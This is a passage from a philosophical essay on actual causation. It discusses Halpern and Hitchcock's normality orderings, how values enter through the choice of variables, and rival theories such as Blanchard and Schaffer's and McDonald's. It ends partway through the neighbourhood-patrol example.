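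Each rank is the number of departures from the three statements. Under this ranking, with the roster held fixed, doctor 1's neglect is a cause of Billy's illness but the inaction of the other 99 doctors is not.

Under the 2005 test, the other doctors again count as causes, because the test allows changes to the roster. Holding the roster fixed excludes them, but it can also exclude the treatment as a cause of Billy's recovery. Suppose doctor 1 does treat Billy and he recovers. The actual world now has rank 1, and the only witness that keeps the roster is the world in which doctor 1 neglects him, which has rank 2, so the treatment does not count as a cause. Halpern counts it as a cause by using the rank 0 world, in which the roster is changed so that nobody has the job, and nobody treats Billy.

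A partial ordering that compares worlds one variable at a time gives all three correct verdicts without holding the roster fixed. The world in which doctor 2 has the job and does it is more typical than the actual world in regard to doctor 1, who no longer neglects anyone, but less typical in regard to doctor 2's assignment. The two worlds are therefore unranked, and the normality clause excludes doctor 2 as a cause. The rank 0 world is at least as typical as the world of the recovery in every respect, so the treatment still counts as a cause. This works only if the ordering does not compare one doctor's assignment with another's. If an administrator adds the seemingly harmless judgment that all assignments are equally unusual, the 99 doctors become causes again.

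### From typical values to an ordering

Halpern and Hitchcock's compact method lets a modeller state a few facts about single variables and derive from them how whole worlds compare in normality. They borrow the technique from Bayesian networks, which store a large probability distribution as a set of small tables. The disjunctive forest fire, with F = max(L, M), illustrates the steps.

First, the modeller states typical values for the variables that depend only on outside factors. Lightning (L = 1) and arson (M = 1) are both atypical, which we write as Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1) and Pl(M = 0) > Pl(M = 1). Pl stands for plausibility, which works like probability except that its values need not be numbers and some may be incomparable.

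Second, each variable that depends on others gets a conditional plausibility table. The table for F has one row for each combination of lightning and match, and each row gives the plausibility of a fire and of no fire. Both entries are needed because, unlike with probabilities, the plausibility of a fire does not determine the plausibility of no fire. A variable that depends directly on k yes-or-no variables needs 2ᵏ rows, so the tables are short when each variable depends directly on only a few others. When a variable depends on many, a formula may replace the table. For example, the result of an election with 11 voters depends on 2,048 combinations of votes, but "six or more votes win" covers them all.

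Third, every world gets one plausibility for each variable, and the modeller compares worlds variable by variable. In this table, + marks a typical value and − an atypical one:

| Match | Lightning | Fire | M | L | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | + | + | + |
| No | No | Yes | + | + | − |
| No | Yes | Yes | + | − | + |
| No | Yes | No | + | − | − |
| Yes | No | Yes | − | + | + |
| Yes | No | No | − | + | − |
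| Yes | Yes | Yes | − | − | + |
| Yes | Yes | No | − | − | − |

The quiet forest in the first row is more normal than every other world. A fire from lightning alone is more normal than a fire from lightning and a match, but the method does not rank it against a fire from a match alone. The method ranks 19 of the 28 pairs of worlds.

Two default rules shorten the statement further. The first, Normal Causality, makes it typical for a variable to take the value that its equation gives and atypical to take any other, unless the modeller says otherwise. The table for F is then unnecessary, since the equation already contains it. The second rule, Minimality, makes the plausibilities of different variables incomparable unless the modeller compares them. The whole extended model now takes three lines:

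F = max(L, M)
Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1)
Pl(M = 0) > Pl(M = 1)

A modeller who thinks arson worse than lightning, because it is illegal and immoral, can replace the last two lines with one:

Pl(M = 0) > Pl(L = 0) > Pl(L = 1) > Pl(M = 1).

A fire from lightning alone is now more normal than a fire from a match alone, and the ordering ranks 22 pairs. (Halpern and Hitchcock's rule for comparing worlds needs a small repair here. As printed, it allows one value to be paired with two others, so the missing match makes up for the lightning, and a lightning fire ties with a quiet forest. Pairing each value only once gives the intended order.)

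The short form saves space and makes the ordering harder to rig. A modeller who can rank every world freely can demote only the one witness that blocks a desired verdict. When the ranking comes from typical values, the modeller has to change an entry that also moves other worlds, and a critic can ask whether those other changes are believable. Explicit exceptions let the modeller demote a single witness again, so a critic should probably read them first.

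### What the ordering takes from the equations

Under Normal Causality, the causal model and the normality ordering are written separately, but part of the ordering comes from the model. Suppose an investigator finds that the wood was wet, so the correct equation is F = min(L, M). A fire from lightning alone satisfied the old equation but violates the new one, and the same lightning without a fire is now typical. The ordering changes even though no one has revised how normal they consider arson.

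The ordering depends on the equations, but reordering the worlds does not change the equations. A dispute over the ordering may therefore turn out to be about a fact, such as how wet the wood was, which an experiment can settle. It would help if authors marked which comparisons they had stated and which the default rule had filled in.

The philosopher Franz Huber went further and proposed recovering the equations from the ranking of worlds, so that a single structure would supply both the equations and the normality ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock reply with a variant of the pen story. Let C = 1 if the department chair forbids faculty members to take pens. Professor Smith ignores the policy and takes one. The model must represent both that he would take a pen under the policy and that doing so violates it. It could not do this if one ordering determined both what he would do and what is normal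 for him to do. In a two-layer model, the equation describes his behaviour, and an explicit exception to Normal Causality makes leaving the pen typical when C = 1. Every norm that people actually break will need an exception of this kind.

Even where no norm is at stake, treating it as typical for variables to follow their equations can have a strange result: an intermediate step may not count as a cause because it worked as it should. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, by Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens, gives an abstract example that fits a backup generator. There is a 10 per cent chance of a power cut. A power cut starts the generator, and the lights stay on if the generator runs or there is no power cut. One night the power fails, the generator starts and the lights stay on. Surely the generator is a cause of the lights staying on. But the only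 witness for this is a world with a power cut in which the generator fails to start, which violates the generator's equation. That world is less normal than what happened, so the generator does not count as a cause.

### Frequency, policy and law in one ordering

A lawyer who wants to convict an arsonist might argue that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that a statute prohibited fires in the forest at that time of year, and that a forest fire was to be expected from such an act. Halpern and Hitchcock use this example to show that people defend a normality ordering piece by piece. The lawyer's three points rest on foresight, law and the equation for the fire, respectively, but all go into the same ordering. Halpern and Hitchcock know that they are combining different senses of "normal", and they leave the word "deliberately ambiguous" because they conjecture that frequencies and rules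 affect causal judgements in roughly similar ways.

Some of the entries could come from the law. Halpern and Hitchcock mention statutes, the terms of a contract and the "reasonable person" standard in tort law. If a seat belt falls below the legal standard of strength, a court can treat it as a cause of a passenger's death. If it meets the standard but breaks under extreme forces, the blame goes to the circumstances of the crash. The second belt was legally normal, although it did not do what a seat belt is for. A modeler who writes a single entry for "belt holds" would have to choose between the legal standard and proper function.

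Beckers and Vennekens object to the single ordering and to the lack of probabilities. They use CP-logic instead, a language in which each causal law lists its possible effects and their probabilities. In their version of the pen story, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, so both take one with probability 0.56. They write a norm as a second probability, in curly brackets after the first, to show how often the event should happen. For example, 0.7{0} means that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 but should never take one. The bracketed number doesn't affect the model's predictions, and it replaces the first number only when someone asks about causes.

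They then measure the strength of a cause C of an outcome E as a product:

P(no E if an intervention removes C) × P(no C).

In the first factor, the model holds fixed the parts of the actual story that the definition treats as essential. In the second, a higher value means that C's absence would have been more normal. Both factors use norms in place of probabilities. The desk would not have run out of pens if either person had not taken one, so the first factor is 1 for both. The professor's strength is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, and the assistant's is 1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2. If the department had no policy, the professor's strength would fall to 0.3. The generator gets 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, as it should.

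Probabilities also help when an outcome could have failed in many ways. In one such case, you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Otherwise you get 100 more throws and win only if none is a 1, which has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Your first throw is a 1, and it obviously won you the car. But in any world where you lose, some later throw must land on 1, which is also atypical. No such world is at least as normal as what happened, so the first throw has no witness under Halpern and Hitchcock's clause. Relaxing the clause isn't enough if the grade still depends on the best witness, since the likeliest single way to lose has a probability of only 0.09. Beckers and Vennekens add up all the ways to lose and get a strength of nearly 0.9. If any first throw below 7 wins, a winning first throw is typical, so the clause would again exclude it, but Beckers and Vennekens give it a strength of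 0.4.

Their measure gives the assistant a strength of 0.2 whether or not the professor was allowed to take pens. But in the replication by Sytsma and colleagues, the assistant's rating rose when the professor had permission. The measure cannot accommodate this result because it calculates each person's strength separately, though Halpern and Hitchcock's comparison of rival witnesses can. The bracket notation also settles conflicts between norm and frequency in advance, because a norm always overrides the probability. How to settle these conflicts is a normative choice, but the author of a particular model cannot make it.

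### Experiments on what people mean by "normal"

Halpern and Hitchcock want to describe how people judge causes, so a mixed ordering would be right for them if people's own sense of "normal" is mixed. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, tested whether it is, using 92 people recruited online and 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount for each quantity, another third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave a "normal" amount. Participants put the average for television at four hours a day and the normal amount at about three.

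Across the 20 quantities, both averages and ideals helped predict what people called normal. With the amounts on a logarithmic scale, the weights were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. The average alone explained 93 per cent of the variation, and adding the ideal raised this to 96 per cent. For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected averages and ideals to differ. In a later study they taught participants about an invented category, and people again combined what was common with what was good.

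People's tendency to treat what is common as required is well documented, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) reviews the evidence. Children aged 4 to 13 who hear that a group usually listens to one kind of music disapprove of a member who prefers another, and some explain that it is "not allowed". Adults in 30 European countries tend to rate questionable behaviour, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more justifiable when they think it is more common.

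For causal judgements, the main evidence is that frequencies and rules produce the same pattern. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two earlier experiments by Kominsky and colleagues. In one, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than some number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed more than 11 on the dice, which is very unlikely, than when he needed more than 2. In the other, a motion detector goes off if two people are in a room. People rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not supposed to be there than when he was supposed to be. In both experiments, the effect disappeared when either factor alone was enough to produce the outcome.

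Two kinds of norm can have similar effects without having a fixed relative weight. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine the two, and the available results differ on which matters more. In the television study, the average counted for about twice as much as the ideal. In a 2009 experiment that Icard and colleagues cite, Roxborough and Cumby changed the pen story so that assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while faculty members were forbidden to take them but always did. People tended to name the professor as the cause and not the assistant, so the rule mattered more than the habit. The tasks are too different to compare the weights directly, but the results don't support any single formula for combining the two norms.

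People also disagree about the moral part of a normality ordering. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2008 that participants with opposing views on abortion and euthanasia reached opposing judgements about what the people in the stories had caused. In such cases people share no common ordering, so any ordering an author publishes will reflect one side's moral views.

Some evidence also suggests that an ordering records too little. A study of 1,008 people by a team that included Knobe and Icard looked at outcomes that required two people's actions. Breaking a norm raised a person's causal rating, and the increase was larger when the other person had also broken one. An effect that varies in size is hard to derive from an ordering, because an ordering contains no magnitudes. The team had predicted this result from a model in which people sample possible alternatives and norms affect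 which ones they sample.

Mixing the senses of "normal" hides information from anyone who wants to check a verdict, though it may do little harm in conversation. Experiments in *Learning from explanations* showed that people who know the causal structure can infer from "E because C" whether C was normal. The pattern was the same for statistical and prescriptive normality, so a listener could presumably tell that C was abnormal without knowing whether it was rare or forbidden. Splitting norms into two kinds only partly solves this problem. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) follows Halpern in separating descriptive from prescriptive norms, but its prescriptive group still contains morals, laws, institutional policies and the proper functioning of machines, so the seat belt that met the legal standard but broke is both normal and abnormal within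 that group.

The compact form has few enough entries for an author to label each with its sense and its source. The author must also decide how to rank alternatives when their labels conflict, and leaving them unranked affects the verdicts too. In the original pen story, the professor's leaving the pen is more normal by policy, but his taking it is more normal by frequency, since faculty members usually do. If the ordering leaves the two unranked, the professor's witness is not at least as normal as what happened, so his act is not a cause of the shortage. The assistant's act is not a cause either, because assistants usually take pens and no rule forbids it. To reach the verdict that Knobe and Fraser's participants gave, the author has to state that policy outranks frequency.

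## How values enter through the choice of variables

Stating that policy outranks frequency changes the ranof worlds and leaves the equations unchanged. The two-layer design depends on those equations being factual. But someone has to choose the variables before writing equations that relate them, and values can enter through that choice.

Halpern and Hitchcock concede that because the choice of variables is partly subjective, judgements about actual causes are too, even before anyone adds a normality ordering. One of their examples is a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's poor training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up with his girlfriend. All four answers are reasonable, and a causal model can give any of them if it includes the right variables. The experts can choose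 different variables, and so reach different answers, without disagreeing about any equation.

The choice of variables can bring values into a model without making anything in it false. Suppose the police form for accidents has boxes for speed and alcohol but none for road design. Road design will never appear as a cause in the statistics, even if every entry is accurate. Whoever designed the form may have had a good reason to leave it out, such as wanting to know which drivers to prosecute, but that reason concerns the form's purpose rather than the causes of accidents.

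### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The story of the two rocks shows how much can depend on the choice. Suzy and Billy both throw at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A simple model has three variables: ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws, and BS = 1 if the bottle shatters. The equation is

BS = max(ST, BT).

This is the disjunctive forest fire again, so by the Halpern-Pearl test both throws are causes. Most people would say that only Suzy's was.

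The equation is nevertheless correct. The bottle does shatter if either child throws, and any number of experiments with rocks and bottles would confirm it. The trouble is that the model cannot distinguish this story from one in which both rocks hit at the same moment, when it would be reasonable to call both throws causes. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add two variables. SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact. The equations become

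SH = ST
BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH).

| Situation | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (actual) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws, with BH held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suzy's throw passes the test. If an intervention sets Billy's throw to 0, the bottle shatters when she throws and survives when she does not. To show that Billy's throw is a cause, we would have to set Suzy's to 0. The bottle then survives without his throw, as step 2(a) requires. But step 2(b) requires the bottle to shatter with his throw even if BH keeps its actual value of 0, and the last row shows that the bottle survives in that case. No other division of the variables satisfies both steps, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

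Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that, to show that one event rather than another caused an outcome, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which event caused it. Lawyers already argue this way. A prosecutor might present evidence about the side on which the bullet entered to prove that one gunman's shot killed the victim and another's did not.

The bottle is a weak example of values entering a model, though, because the order of arrival is a fact, and a modeller who knows it and leaves it out has withheld evidence. Still, the order matters only because somebody wants to know which rock broke the bottle. A parent who has forbidden both children to throw rocks may not care, and three variables are enough for that parent's purpose.

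### Guidelines for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock judge a set of variables by whether its equations mislead anyone about the effects of interventions. This test rules out many sets of variables. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A yes-or-no variable for a solid push is enough until we add a burglar alarm that any push sets off. We then need three values, for no push, a normal push and a solid push, because a normal push triggers the alarm but does not open the door.

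A variable that ignores timing can also make a model's equations inconsistent. Suppose a camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and if he goes, his unattended campfire will burn the forest. C = 1 if he goes, and F = 1 if the forest burns at some point. Then C = 1 − F, since a fire keeps him at home, and F = C, since his trip starts one. No values satisfy both equations. The model needs one variable for the forest in May and another for the forest in June. A single variable with separate values for a May fire and a June fire would not work, because the equation for C would then imply that starting a fire in June would send him camping at the beginning of the month.

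Different variables must also be logically independent. If Martha had not said "hello", she could not have said it loudly, but saying "hello" is not a cause of saying it loudly. A model with a variable for each would allow a meaningless intervention in which she says "hello" loudly without saying "hello". The opposite mistake is to use one variable for things that can vary separately. Suppose H = 1 means that Suzy's rock hits the bottle and H = 0 means that Billy's does. This leaves out the cases in which both rocks hit or neither does, and the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw in the resulting model.

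Some variables have a value only if certain conditions hold. A man named Jones who dies shortly before his 80th birthday would not have died then if he had never been born, yet no coroner would list his birth as a cause of death. Halpern and Hitchcock explain this by the choice of variable. Let D = 1 if Jones dies shortly before his birthday and D = 0 if he goes on living. Both values presuppose that he was born, so D has no value if he was not, and his birth cannot be a cause in the model. This restriction is sensible because a coroner wants to know what made the difference between dying and surviving, but it comes from the coroner's question, not from the facts about Jones.

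These guidelines make the choice of variables less arbitrary than the word "subjective" suggests, because a critic can show that a bad choice gives wrong predictions. But the guidelines usually leave several acceptable models, as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge.

### Moving a verdict between layers

Norms may enter through the choice of variables, since in several of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples a modeller can get the same verdict from either the variables or the normality ordering. In the story of the needless antidote, either the normality ordering or an extra variable for neutralized poison keeps the antidote from counting as a cause.

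A story about a train shows the two methods in turn. An engineer throws a switch that sends the train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on schedule. If the switch S is the only candidate in the model, throwing it cannot be a cause of the arrival, because the train arrives whatever the value of S. Halpern and Hitchcock then add LB and RB, for whether something is blocking the left track or the right one. Neither track is in fact blocked. We can write the equation for the train's arrival as

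T = S × (1 − LB) + (1 − S) × (1 − RB).

Setting S to 0 and RB to 1 stops the train. With S = 1, the train arrives whether or not the right track is blocked, so throwing the switch now counts as a cause. The normality clause can reverse this result again, because the witness contains a blocked track, which is atypical. A modeller who doesn't want the switch to count as a cause can therefore either leave out the variables for blocked tracks or rank blocked tracks as abnormal. A critic can read the modeller's choice only in the second case, where the normality ranking records it.

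In the staged poisoning, a norm moves from the ordering into a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock can replace their exception for the second bodyguard, who poisons the drink only after the antidote is in, with a variable I for his intentions. If I = 0, they are benign and he never adds poison. If I = 1, they are deceitful and he adds it only after the antidote. If I = 2, they are murderous and he adds it regardless. Higher values are less typical. For the antidote to be a cause, some world with poison and no antidote would have to be at least as normal as the actual world:

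| World | Antidote | Intentions | Poison | Does the poison follow its equation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Yes | Deceitful | Yes | Yes |
| Witness | No | Deceitful | Yes | No |
| Witness | No | Murderous | Yes | Yes |
| Witness | No | Benign | Yes | No |

Each witness is more typical than the actual world in one respect, because it has no antidote. But in each, either the poison variable violates its equation or the intentions are worse. So no witness is at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

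This model needs no exception in the ordering, but it still contains the norm. What was an exception about how a bodyguard behaves is now a ranking of three intentions, which are themselves moral categories. Adding the variable for neutralized poison, by contrast, replaces a norm with a fact, since a chemist could test the coffee without having any view about poisoning.

A norm is harder to spot when it is part of a variable's definition. Halpern and Hitchcock's model of Anne's spilt petrol and Bob's cigarette includes a variable that is 1 if Anne is negligent, and an equation that makes her spill the petrol exactly when she is. By their definition, a negligent person should have been aware of a risk. Two people might agree about everything Anne did but disagree about how careful she should have been, and so enter different values. If one enters 0, the equation implies that there was no spill,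 although the petrol is on the ground. The modeller could avoid this by using a variable for what Anne did, such as leaving the cap off the can, and then stating in the normality layer that leaving it off falls short of due care.

Facts can also end up in the normality layer. Suppose a dam holds in abnormally heavy rain and a town escapes a flood. If it is atypical for a dam to break, its holding does not count as a cause of the town's escape, the same problem as with the backup generator. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest making the typical behaviour of the dam depend on the rain, so that breaking in such heavy rain is not atypical, even though this dam would not have broken. This puts an engineering fact, how dams generally behave in heavy rain, into the normality ordering.

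The modeller therefore partly chooses where to draw the boundary between the layers. Someone who looked for norms only in the normality layer would find the exception about the bodyguard but miss the definition of negligence.

### Which possibilities a model allows for

Halpern and Hitchcock think that once someone has chosen suitable variables, the world determines the equations. Jenn McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that a further choice is needed, because a model is accurate only relative to a set of background possibilities, which she calls a modal profile. One way to specify a modal profile is to list the facts about the situation that the model holds fixed.

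Her simplest example is Alice, a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet things. Alice lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Let X = 1 if the chip is red and Y = 1 if Alice pecks. The equation Y = X then implies that if the chip were red, Alice would peck. That is true given how the factory works, because its only red chips are scarlet. With the same pigeon and the same variables, it is false if the chip could have been any colour, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

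The possibilities a modeller allows also affect which variables the modeller may use. Suppose one switch controls two lamps. The first is on when the switch is up, and the second is on when it is down. There is only enough copper wire to complete one circuit at a time. If we hold the amount of wire fixed, the lamps must share a variable, because separate variables would allow an impossible intervention that turns both on. If we allow that there could have been more wire, both lamps could be on at once, so they need separate variables.

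The possibilities a causal model includes can affect which events are causes in it. In one example, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. The greenhouse is open only from 12:00 to 12:15, the tearoom has biscuits only during the same 15 minutes, and getting from one to the other takes at least 20 minutes. If we hold all this fixed, the Prince can water the plant or eat biscuits but not both. McDonald shows that a model with one variable for these two options is accurate, and that in this model eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt. By the same reasoning, not watering the plant caused the stomach ache that the biscuits gave him. Both verdicts sound wrong, because in an obvious sense he could have watered the plant and also eaten the biscuits.

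Halpern and Hitchcock's guidelines can deal with these cases one at a time. If X has separate values for scarlet, other reds and all remaining colours, an equation on which Alice pecks only at scarlet is true whatever the factory makes. With separate variables for watering and eating, the biscuits no longer cause the wilting. But McDonald gives two reasons why a modeller could not remove the need for further choices by adding detail until the model covered every possibility.

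McDonald takes one example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger. A cylinder of gas sits in a water bath at constant temperature, with a plunger on top that can be locked in place or left free to move. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, the volume affects the pressure, and a weight on the plunger makes no difference. When the plunger is free, the weight affects the pressure, the pressure and temperature determine the volume, and the volume determines the plunger's position. Unlocking the plunger therefore changes the equations, not just the values of the variables. McDonald concludes that no single model can represent both states.

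The other reason is that a model that included every physically possible alternative would count far too many things as causes. Suppose a car was parked in a suburb of Seattle in 1932. It is physically possible, though wildly unlikely, that the car instead travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan in 2019 and exploded, killing the first Covid-19 patient before the virus spread. If the model includes this possibility, the parked car is a direct cause of the pandemic, and so is almost everything else that happened early enough to affect it.

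Every usable model therefore leaves out some possibilities. McDonald argues that if modellers keep only the possibilities people take seriously, they bring judgements about what is likely or normal back into the causal model.

McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, describes the set of possibilities as a hidden parameter in causal claims. On this view, "eating biscuits caused the plant to wilt" is incomplete until the speaker says what to hold fixed. Once someone has specified the possibilities, what causes what does not depend on anyone's mind or language, a position she calls realism. She gives up only what she calls objectivity, the claim that there is a single correct causal structure.

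Her argument shows that the causal layer contains a choice, but not that the choice is always ethical. Choosing which colours of paint chip to include in a model doesn't involve anyone's values, but other choices might. For example, a hospital inquiry that treats staffing levels as fixed can find causes only in what the staff did. If it allows that the hospital could have employed more nurses, it may find that short staffing was also a cause.

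### Energy policy and the meaning of "sex"

The philosopher Georgie Statham argues that normative commitments can alter causal structure itself, and she applies this to disputes over energy policy. In an invented and much simplified example, a region uses 100 units of electricity, with 30 from nuclear plants, 20 from renewables and 50 from coal. One group treats renewables as fixed, so in its model closing the nuclear plants raises coal to 80. Another group thinks the government must replace any nuclear plant it closes with renewables, so in its model closing the plants raises renewables to 50 and leaves coal at 50. The second group's model has an equation linking renewables to nuclear power that the first group's lacks, so the two groups disagree about whether closing the plants would increase the use of coal.

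Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that "must" does not belong in an equation. If the second group is predicting what the government would do, evidence can show whether it is right. If it is saying what the government ought to do, that belongs in the normality layer. Both groups could accept the equation

coal = 100 − nuclear − renewables

and argue openly about how much renewable power to build.

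This reply deals well with the two models, but when the people arguing are also the ones who will decide, they can't use an experiment to determine which of their own options to treat as fixed. The shared equation also fixes the region's consumption at 100 units. A third group, which thinks people ought to use less electricity, would want consumption to be a variable too.

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the variables themselves. They argue that sex, for example, is partly made up of social norms. A causal model usually treats sex as a trait that a person simply has and that affects other things, such as her work or income. But suppose that part of what it means to be a woman in some society is that others expect her to look after children. The expectation is then part of her sex, not an effect of it, just as Martha's saying "hello" is not a cause of her saying it loudly. It is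 also unclear what it would mean to change someone's sex while leaving the expectation as it was. The earlier loan example, in which changing an applicant's gender flipped the decision if an intermediate check kept its result, assumes that this difficulty does not arise.

Professor Smith's job is a simpler example. Part of being a faculty member rather than an assistant is being subject to certain rules, including the one about pens. If we ask what would have happened if Smith had been an assistant, we cannot keep him under the faculty's rules, because changing his job means changing the rules that apply to him.

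This does not force modellers to put their own values into the equations. A sociologist can find out what people expect of women without sharing the expectation. Deciding how much of that expectation the variable "sex" should include is harder. Suppose a bank turns down applicants who have taken time off to raise children. The bank is arguably responding to sex itself if "sex" includes the expectation of childcare, but to something that sex merely influences if it does not. The definition can therefore affect what counts as discrimination, and any measure of fairness built on the model will depend on that choice.

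### Independence, stability and declaration

Someone who wants to keep the causal layer factual can appeal to the requirement of independence. In McDonald's account of accuracy, what different variables represent must not be related by logic, by meaning, or as part to whole. Woodward requires that a modeller be able to set any variable to any of its values without forcing another to take a particular value, except by causing it to. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a model with separate variables for sex and for the norms that constitute it fails this requirement.

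A modeller can use the requirement to detect that the variables overlap, but not to decide which of them to keep. If the modeller merges them, he or she can no longer tell from the model whether the trait or the norms made the difference. The modeller also has to decide which possibilities to allow before applying the requirement. For example, whether the two lamps were independent depended on whether there could have been more wire.

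Another defence is that a verdict deserves more trust if it stays the same as variables are added. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a series of models, each with one more variable than the last. If the verdict keeps switching between yes and no, a lawyer should be able to object when her opponent relies on, say, the seventh model. If every model after a certain point gives the same verdict, that is a strong reason to think the model at that point has enough variables.

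They suspect that a new variable changes a verdict only if it changes the pattern of routes from causes to outcome. In the forest fire example, adding a small brush fire between the lightning and the main fire lengthens an existing route but does not change the verdict. In the rock story, adding variables for the two hits creates a new route, on which Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, and Billy's throw no longer counts as a cause.

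Halpern and Hitchcock left the general conditions for stability as an open problem. Halpern later proved that if a verdict depends on the equations alone, adding variables can reverse it endlessly, but that this cannot happen under suitable assumptions about normality. This result weakens stability as evidence that the causal layer can stand alone, because the guarantee of stability comes partly from the normality layer.

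Stability also cannot reveal a factor that nobody thought to add, or a questionable definition that every model in the series shares. For example, verdicts about drivers based on the police form with no box for road design could remain stable for decades.

The remaining reply is to accept that choosing variables involves values and to treat the choice as one more declared parameter. McDonald similarly proposes making the modal profile an explicit part of a model's interpretation. An author could publish the definition of each variable, the values it can take and the facts the model holds fixed. In the energy dispute, the third group could then see that the model fixes consumption at 100 units and object to that assumption.

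Stating which variables a model uses helps a critic less than stating its norms. Someone who disputes the rule about pens can reuse the model's equations, but someone who thinks an accident model should include road design needs new equations, and therefore evidence about roads that the author may never have collected. It is also much easier to dispute a listed variable than to notice a missing one. No author can list everything a model leaves out, but authors can name the variables they considered and rejected, and explain why. A critic of the police form could then at least check whether its designer had considered road design.

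## Theories that drop the normality ordering or put it elsewhere

A theory of causation may not need a normality ordering if a better choice of variables can give the right verdict about the needless antidote. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer defend this view in *Cause without Default* (2017). Others keep a distinction between normal and abnormal but put it elsewhere. Ned Hall bases it on what a system does when nothing acts on it, while Peter Menzies and Franz Huber use it to help determine what would have happened otherwise. Where a theory puts the distinction affects what people have to argue about when they disagree over an omission, such as the neighbour's failure to water the flowers.

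### Better models instead of defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer treat a wrong verdict as a reason to suspect the model. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald quotes their remark that causal models are representations, so one can ask whether a particular model is faithful to reality.

Their main example of an omission, which Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, discusses at length, involves a gardener and the Queen of England. Some flowers die because nobody waters them, and either of the two could have saved them. Let G = 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q = 1 if the Queen does, and S = 1 if they survive. The equation is

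S = max(G, Q).

All three variables are in fact 0. Changing either G or Q to 1 saves the flowers, so both omissions pass the but-for test, but most people would name only the gardener's as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock can keep both variables and rank a world in which the Queen waters the flowers as less normal than the actual one. Blanchard and Schaffer instead remove Q, because they think a model should not include possibilities that we are unwilling to take seriously. The equation becomes S = G, so the Queen's omission can no longer be a cause in the model. Schaffer needs a restriction like this because he has argued in several papers that absences can be causes.

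Blanchard and Schaffer also object to defaults directly, because the standards behind "normal" can conflict and a theorist who may choose among them has "leeway to hand-write the result she wants". They think the concept of causation is free of norms and that biases interfere when people apply it. On this view, Professor Smith and the assistant both caused the shortage of pens, and the participants who denied that the assistant caused it were mistaken.

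A bias towards blaming rule-breakers could explain that experiment. It fits less well with the experiments in which either factor alone was enough to produce the outcome, where people rated the more normal factor higher. To explain both results, Blanchard and Schaffer would need a bias whose effect changes with the causal structure.

Fischer's main objection concerns the possibilities that "we" take seriously. Suppose someone believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's. By Blanchard and Schaffer's rule, this person should keep the Queen's variable, Q, and drop the gardener's, G. This odd opinion then changes the equation, whereas in a two-layer model it would change only a ranking that others could reverse. Fischer concludes that if judgements about normality are unclear, it is better to keep them in the defaults than to let them affect the whole model.

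Under Blanchard and Schaffer's approach, the homeowner and her neighbour would have to argue about which variables belong in the model. The homeowner could say that the neighbour's help was a serious possibility, and the neighbour could deny it. If they agreed to include that possibility, the neighbour's failure to help would count as a cause. Any remaining reluctance to call it a cause would be due to bias or to pragmatics, meaning what is useful or fair to mention rather than what is true.

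### A rule for adding variables

In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald also wants to do without defaults, but she finds one of Blanchard and Schaffer's conditions too vague. They require a model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of a situation, but they don't explain which structure is essential. She replaces this condition with a rule she calls Evident Mediation.

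Evident Mediation concerns variables that come between two others. Suppose a model contains X and Z, and the modeller adds a variable N that depends on X and affects Z. N is fully mediating if it replaces X in the equation for Z, and partially mediating if X stays in that equation alongside N. When Suzy is the only one who throws a rock, for example, a variable for her rock hitting the bottle is fully mediating, because the bottle shatters if the rock hits it, however the rock got there. A modeller can safely leave out fully mediating variables, and must leave out most of them, since countless events happen between any cause and its effect. But Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event whose variable would be partially mediating, provided the model stays accurate with that variable added.

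McDonald uses the rule to answer a problem that Hall raised. A neighbourhood patrol is on duty, nobody attempts a burglary, and a family sleeps peacefully through the night. The patrol does not seem to be a cause of their peaceful night, though it would have been if it had stopped a burglar. Let B = 1 if a burglar tries to break in, P = 1 if the patrol is on duty, and S = 1 if the family sleeps peacefully. Then

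S = max(1 − B, P).

This has the same form as the equation for the needless antidote. Now let N = 1 if the patrol stops a burglary. The equations become

N = B × P
S = max(1 − B, N).

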